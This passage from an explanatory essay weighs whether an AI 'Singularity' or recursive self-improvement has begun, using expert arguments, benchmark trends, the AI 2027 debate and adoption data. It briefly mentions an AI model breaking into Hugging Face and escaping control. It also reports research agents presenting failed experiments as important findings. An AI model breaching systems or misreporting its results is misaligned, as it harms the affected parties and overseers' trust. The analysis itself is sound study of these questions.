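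In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, written before Clark's lecture, the cognitive scientist Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the word. He tries several definitions himself and argues that none has been met. People can still switch the machines off, so technology hasn't escaped human control. Nobody has merged with AI through a brain implant. He doesn't think the future has become impossible to foresee, and AI is nowhere near surpassing people at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. He thinks current systems can do at most two of the ten demanding tasks he set in a bet about human-level AI.

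Marcus also cites companies that announced AI would replace staff and then quietly hired people again. This is weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up research, because either way a firm may misjudge what its software can do or how hard it is to reorganise around it. Marcus takes the incremental view, doubting that there will ever be "a single magic moment" that our descendants call the Singularity. Altman's essay, which Marcus dismisses as self-contradictory, also said that the singularity comes bit by bit.

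Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney define the term more strictly in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). Their definition requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and is more intelligent than humans. They argue that current AI meets neither condition. A language model's parameters stay fixed once developers finish training it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. To make a better model, people have to start another training run and supply the data.

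The argument about fixed parameters proves less than it seems to. Good's chain needs each machine to design a better successor, and a machine can do that without changing itself, just as an engineer can design a faster calculator without getting better at arithmetic. The argument about who runs the process is stronger. If people choose the data and start each training run, the process can't go faster than they do.

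Their other argument is that there is "no single ladder" of intelligence on which machines could pass us, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. This is a serious problem for any chart with "intelligence" on one axis. Good's definition still works, because it requires a machine to beat every person at every intellectual activity, which one can check task by task. The date then depends on whichever ability machines acquire last, as with the Metaculus questions.

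### Crossing a horizon unnoticed

Bostrom described how Altman could be right without anyone being able to tell. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared the Singularity to falling into a black hole, where people "glide over the hole's event horizon" and can never return, yet to them "everything still seems the same as before".

A gradual change can still have an exact point of no return. Suppose a boat with a top speed of 10 km/h is travelling down a river towards a waterfall. The current is 2 km/h at the dock and gets 1 km/h faster with every kilometre downstream. Eight kilometres down, the current matches the boat's top speed, and beyond that point the boat can't get back. The passengers wouldn't notice passing it, because the current increases smoothly and the water looks the same as it did a hundred metres earlier.

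So someone can believe in a real threshold without predicting a dramatic day. We can't conclude that there is no threshold because daily life seems ordinary, or that we have just crossed one because a week was eventful.

The comparison helps Altman less than it might seem. The boat's captain can find the point of no return by comparing the speed of the current with the boat's top speed. A traveller falling into a black hole can't locate the horizon this way, because its position depends on the whole future, including matter that hasn't fallen in yet. If the Singularity is like the river, somebody should be able to name the two quantities to compare. If it is like the black hole, Altman couldn't have known in June 2025 that we were past the horizon.

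For AI, the obvious comparison is between the pressure to continue development and people's ability to stop it. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman because, in Barrat's view, the Hugging Face breach showed that AI had "slipped from our control". But Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI was able to shut its models down. Shutting down two models is much easier than stopping an industry. More than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments that month to prepare ways of slowing development, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He was describing strong pressure to continue, but the request makes sense only if the signatories think people can still overcome that pressure.

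Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because current systems don't keep learning from experience. Using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". His reason is close to Riemer and Peter's point about fixed parameters.

### How to tell whether it has begun

A claim that a period has begun can be tested even if people identify its start only in hindsight. In December 2008, a committee of American economists announced that the United States had been in recession since December 2007. Nobody had felt it begin on a particular day. The committee used standard measures, such as employment, income and production, and would have found no recession if those had kept rising.

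The declarations of 2026 are not based on any such measures. People in Silicon Valley had made similar declarations in June 2023, when the news site Axios ran a story headlined *The singularity is here, again* (2023). Anyone who announced the Singularity in both years would have been wrong at least once if it were an event, but could have been right both times if it is a period. Quiroz-Gutierrez remarks that, in Altman's version, each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. But a failure wouldn't count as a sign that it hasn't, because the period may only be in its early stages.

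Clark has come closest to proposing a measure. In a newsletter item about Petrichor, a start-up building a biology laboratory for AI systems to use, he calls a massive acceleration in scientific advances "attributable to AI" one of the hallmarks of the singularity. But attribution is the wrong thing to count, because the number of advances attributable to AI can rise without science speeding up. Suppose a field produces ten important results a year, all of them by people, and five years later it still produces ten, eight of them by machines.

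A better test would be whether the total rate of progress keeps rising as machines do a growing share of research, and rises faster than it did when people did the work. If it does, something like Vinge's feedback has begun. Machines doing nearly all the research at the old rate would not meet this test. Somebody would have to choose the measure of progress in advance, and people will disagree about it. A count of mathematical papers, for instance, would reward quantity. In *Import AI 482*, Clark suspects that people may spend tens or hundreds of times as long understanding machine-written mathematics as the machines spent producing it.

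Petrichor also shows why the total might lag. The company promises to return data to its AI customers "as quickly as the biology allows". A laboratory that never closes would remove some delays, but cells would not grow any faster.

Forecasters could test Vinge's prediction horizon separately by recording each year what they expect two years ahead and checking whether their errors grow. In June 2025, Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and the work on the Jacobian conjecture suggests that he was right. One possible meaning of "past the event horizon" is that we had already passed a point beyond which forecasts fail. Altman's forecast is only slight evidence against that, because it is a single prediction by an insider, made a year ahead.

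### What is left of the idea

The Singularity can be defined as a long period without weakening the idea. Vinge allowed for a soft takeoff that lasts years and has no clear beginning, but he insisted on superhuman intelligence and expected it to drive progress much faster than people can. Kurzweil's period includes both. Altman's includes them as a prospect for the 2030s, though he also reassures readers that in the most important ways life "may not be wildly different". Shalizi drops the superhuman minds and Brooks drops the runaway progress, and their periods are hard to tell apart from ordinary industrial history.

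Redefining the Singularity as a period answers the objection to a single date, but leaves open Thorstad's question of why growth should keep accelerating for as long as advocates need. A slower Singularity needs less growth in any one year, but it has to avoid diminishing returns for more years. The redefinition also doesn't explain how society would absorb the results. The argument relies on the assumption that people will adapt. Altman, for example, writes that they are "capable of adapting to almost anything".

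The pace could also differ between the laboratory and the rest of the world. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the AI companies could take far longer to change daily life. In that case, a few researchers might experience something close to the event Vinge described, while for most other people the change would be closer to Brooks's period.

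## Whether AI that does research breaks the historical pattern

Electric motors took thirty years to spread through American factories, but that may be a poor guide to AI, which might help to organise its own adoption and design its own successor.

### The case for a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) still expect AI to follow the older pattern. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, with three kinds of progress running at different speeds: researchers improve the methods, developers build applications with them, and people and organisations adopt the applications.

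In a restatement for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they divide adoption into two stages. Individuals have to learn to use a new tool, and organisations and laws may then have to change around it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan suggested how to measure progress at each of the four stages. The third column gives examples of what slows each one:

| Stage | What happens | What slows it | How to measure it |
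|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers build more capable models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Developers turn models into products | Products need testing where errors are costly | Studies of how much faster people work |
| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | People are slow to change their habits | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Organisations and laws change | Many people have to agree | Economic statistics |

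The last stage can take the longest. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

Deployment, which means making a product available, is different from diffusion, which is the product's spread into use. An AI company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

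Even heavy use of AI may achieve little if it speeds up a part of the work that wasn't holding the rest back. Narayanan and Kapoor find that earlier software has often made the easy gains already, and that regulation or another outside constraint limits the rest. Competition can also cancel the benefit. For example, two opposing law firms that both learn to write motions twice as fast may file twice as many.

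*AI as Normal Technology* argues that recursive self-improvement wouldn't break the historical pattern, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the system. An AI could redesign itself repeatedly without getting a hospital to change its procedures. But a footnote in the paper says that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. A later AI as Normal Technology talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". This is a large exception, because people who expect the Singularity to be a single event are predicting such a discontinuity.

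### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. They replied to the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

One dispute is about whose adoption of AI matters. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also described a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, while the fastest adopters set the pace. Doctors have used AI without waiting for their hospitals to buy a system,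 and 76 per cent of those in one study said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Asking doctors whether they use AI doesn't measure how often they use it, since a doctor who checks one treatment plan a month and a doctor who consults a chatbot about every patient can both say that they do.

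The argument about the fastest adopters is much stronger for AI companies than for doctors. A feedback loop in AI research requires only that the companies doing the research adopt AI, and those companies are skilled at using it and face little regulation. Hospitals and shipyards could lag by decades without slowing the loop. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the day that paper was published and, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), claimed that the model had helped to engineer itself.

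The AI Futures Project also thinks AI can speed up its own adoption. A language model works enough like a human assistant that a lawyer can start giving it tasks without reorganising the office. The group argues that a superintelligent model could also help cut red tape.

AI that does research could shorten the historical delays considerably without removing them. Suppose a hospital would normally take ten years to adopt a new way of planning treatment: two to build the software, three to retrain staff and rewrite procedures, three for a clinical trial and two to get approval. If AI did the first two jobs overnight, the hospital would still need five years. A ten-year forecast based on history would be badly wrong, but the change would still be gradual.

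The two groups also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. The cars also improved by practising, but took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill somebody. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It sees no reason why future AI couldn't learn from as little practice, or less.

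This is a fair objection to any fixed limit on learning, but a company that teaches a car to drive also has to show that the car is safe. There is a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven in America, so even a car with a perfect record would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before the company could show that it was safer than a human driver. A smarter car would need just as many miles, unless regulators accepted a simulation instead.

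Neither side predicts a literal instant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual increase in automated research rather than a "singular, discontinuous moment". The AI Futures Project replies that "there are no discontinuities in our model" either, and compares its curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The project's scenario still fits the single-event view, because that view allows the event to take place over a very short interval.

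### Where the two groups agree

Later in 2025, members of both groups wrote a joint statement for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", and that if this happens within a decade, the results won't be normal at all. They define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do almost everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

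Before that point, both groups expect that when AI automates one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so research overall will speed up, but not dramatically. They also agree that early 2029 will probably look much like the present. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of that year, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

Their agreement about strong AGI is partly true by definition. A machine that adapts as well as the best humans can also do the redesigning and persuading that slowed the adoption of electricity. The two groups disagree about how such a machine would be developed. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn through long use in the real world, which would limit the pace of development. The AI 2027 authors see current systems as early signs of strong AGI. When they signed the statement, their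 median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They think progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like the AI 2027 team, thought it possible that a single AI system would match or beat expert humans on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. The two groups would draw different conclusions from this. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The AI 2027 team accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work, but thinks it is smaller, and that some tests of research engineering show how close AI is to automating AI research.

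### A sudden rise on a steady trend

Scores on one of the benchmarks in the joint statement have already risen sharply. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard setup.

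Over the same months, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, kept rising at about 14 to 16 points a year. Both results can be right because a percentage score does not distinguish well between ability levels far above or below the difficulty of the test. A child who can barely count and one who can add small numbers both get about zero on an algebra exam, although the second knows much more.

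To see the effect in numbers, suppose the index rises by 1.25 points every month, and each rise multiplies a model's odds of solving a typical game by 2.6. A model that starts at 0.5 per cent has odds of 1 to 199:

| Month | Total rise in the index | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 3.75 | 8% |
| 4 | 5 | 19% |
| 5 | 6.25 | 37% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 61% |

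The test score rises by less than one point in the first month and by about 23 in the last, though the models improve by the same amount each month. Someone who checked only in March and September would see what looked like a sudden jump.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent on 24 July. A curve of the same kind, drawn through the March and September results, gives between 27 and 32 per cent for that date, depending on which day in March it starts from. Three scores from two companies' models can't prove that ability rose smoothly, but a smooth rise is enough to explain them.

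GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, but on the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. An apparent change in a model can therefore be partly a change in the software around it.

An index that combines many tests has the opposite weakness, since it could hide a real jump in one important ability. All benchmarks also share a problem that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes, which is that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complicated work professionals do.

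The straight line on Epoch's index also represents faster growth than it appears to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model gains about 4.5 points each time developers double the computing power used to train it. At that rate, developers would gain 15 points a year by multiplying that computing power by ten every year.

Effective computing power can grow through better algorithms as well as more chips, because a better algorithm reaches the same result with less computation. The training compute of leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and one estimate is that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by 12 to 15 a year, which should add 16 to 18 points to the index. The actual rise is slightly smaller, so bigger budgets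 and a familiar rate of improvement in algorithms are enough to explain it without any extra acceleration from AI doing research.

A steady trend in AI progress is only modest evidence that no feedback loop has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) is a theoretical study of when small improvements in AI start to amplify one another across development cycles. It concludes that this amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can also be rapid without it. It therefore recommends measuring the feedback loop directly, including how well improvements carry over into the next system and how quickly research gets harder.

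### How much of the research AI does

AI companies have published some measures of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, slightly below the figure in Clark's lecture. It also says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and "is not inevitable". Anthropic has also started an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

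Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so an outsider can't tell how much of the rise is real. The company also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI, which is consistent with the ratings even if they are accurate. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, one task after another, the whole project would go only 35 per cent faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

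Writing code is also only one step in research. An engineer who produces eight times as much code may still have to wait for the same experiment to finish on the same chips. According to Second Thoughts, the AI 2027 team estimated that AI had sped up AI research by only 17 per cent as much as they had predicted for that point, while overall progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

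The best evidence about the remaining steps comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study tested an AI agent, a system that can run programs and carry out a long task by itself, on research questions that have no automatic score. It used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which each paper's authors supplied. The papers weren't public yet, so the agent couldn't look up the answers.

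Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and full use of a computer and the web. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions and proposed approaches much like the authors' own. The agents then tested these approaches on small or artificial datasets, found that they didn't work, and presented the failure as an important finding.

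The agents also used their time badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without an acceptance. These reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

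Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that one company's model or a clumsy setup explains the results. But the sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. The graders might also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The study didn't test a human researcher over the same six days, and many people would fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in that time. Kapoor and Narayanan both worked on the study, and its result supports the argument in their essay, although the team published the reviews so that others could judge.

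The tests used earlier models than the one that scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so the result could soon be out of date. Judgement may also be improving. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared Claude's choices of what to do next in AI research with human researchers' choices. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 the newer Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. Choosing a good next step is a large part of research, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents struggled more to recognise, days into a project, that the whole plan was wrong.

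AI agents do much better when a computer can score their work. They have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, where each attempt gets a score and the agent can try again. So far, AI has automated much of the engineering and some of the search in AI research, but it is still weak at deciding what would count as an answer.

### When the loop would sustain itself

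Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask how strong this feedback has to be. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without more researchers, chips or other outside resources. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, this means p is above 1 once the work done by AI is included. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

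An example shows how their test works. They estimate that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient raises the next model's score by about 0.065 points on Epoch's index. The better model then does more of the research. If each point on the index adds 15 per cent to research effort, 0.065 points add about 1 per cent. They also estimate that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient, so the second improvement is as large as the first. If each point adds more than 15 per cent, each improvement is larger than the last.

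To estimate the real figure, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. One influential study found that it slowed them down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold.

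At 9 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement leads to a further 0.59 per cent, then 0.34 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. The loop would more than double the eventual effect of human discoveries, but it would die out if people stopped making them. Progress in this range could be very fast and still depend on adding more researchers and chips every year.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. If the true figure for Anthropic were 2, the loop would add only about 4 per cent a point. Gains on engineering tasks also overstate gains in research as a whole, because faster engineering doesn't make experiments run faster.

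However, the average could also understate the recent gain. Suppose Claude made engineers 1.3 times as productive after the first 8 of the 16 points, and 4 times as productive after all of them. The average gain is still 9 per cent a point, but the gain over the last 8 points is 15 per cent a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

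The threshold is uncertain. One estimate has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year instead of three. If that is right, research yields about twice as much progress, the threshold drops to roughly 7 per cent, and a loop at 9 per cent would already sustain itself. But algorithms improving that fast, on top of the growth in computing power, should have raised Epoch's index by about 25 points a year. The index actually rose by 14 to 16 points a year, which fits the threefold estimate much better.

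Other evidence could raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are putting in much more research effort than the calculation assumes, and algorithms are improving only at the usual rate, each unit of effort is achieving less.

Even a loop that crosses the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably be better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it a thousand times cheaper still leaves the total slightly above $50 million. The speed-up would be dramatic but would end once costs had roughly halved.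 Some algorithms also have a limit to how much they can improve. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

A shortage of chips could have a similar effect. Researchers disagree about how far extra thinking can replace experiments, and one attempt to estimate this from companies' spending was inconclusive. The chips also need buildings and power. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI 2027 is right that AI companies face few obstacles when they adopt their own tools, but if AI-driven research needs more data centres, it still depends on local consent.

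In the loop Altman described, revenue from AI pays for more data centres. This is already happening inside individual companies. It doesn't require machines to do any research, and it could keep progress accelerating if revenue grew fast enough. But it is slower than a loop in which AI does the research, because people have to sell the product and build the data centres.

The model also allows for an acceleration that partly fits both views. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research for progress to accelerate. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much more slowly at running a care home. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.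 It might not stay narrow, since a narrow system could discover a method of learning that works in every domain.

### From code to customers

Software is a good place to look for the effects of AI, because programmers adopted it early and can distribute what they make almost for free. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

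At the top of that range, programmers were doing 2.8 times as much coding to produce 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding. The releases may be larger or better than before, but programmers may also be writing code that nobody has time to check, or improving programs that won't gain any more users. The gain shrinks at each step from writing code to getting it to customers, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages.

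Other businesses report smaller effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, which implies slightly less work for people. These are very small gains for a technology that might soon transform the economy, but executives in retail or construction have no special insight into what AI companies will build.

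In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This could be the low part of the productivity J-curve, but the figures would look the same for a while even if the investment never paid off.

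In US Census Bureau surveys that asked the same question each time, about 18 per cent of American firms said they used AI in November 2025, and about 22 per cent in July 2026. If that rise continued along an S-curve, half of all firms would be using AI by the end of 2029. The climb from 5 to 80 per cent would take between eleven and twelve years, compared with about thirty for the electric share of factory power. The comparison favours AI, because a firm counts as a user even if only one person uses a chatbot, while a factory had to replace its source of power. Eight months of rounded figures also can't show the shape of a curve precisely. Still, they suggest that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, but that people would experience the change over years.

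The AI Futures Project could accept all these figures and still expect a takeoff, because a feedback loop inside an AI company need not affect a national average. The surveys are better evidence about how the results of a takeoff would later spread to everyone else.

That step is already very short in some cases. Developers used AI to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. Rewriting a large program by hand can take a team many months, and companies often put it off for years because customers get nothing new at first.

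Rewriting a program suits AI particularly well. The old program shows what the new one has to do, so developers can run both and compare the results, and the same team can decide when to switch. A hospital replacing its records system would also have to transfer its patients' histories, retrain its nurses and satisfy a regulator. An AI company improving its own training software is much more like Bun's developers than like the hospital.
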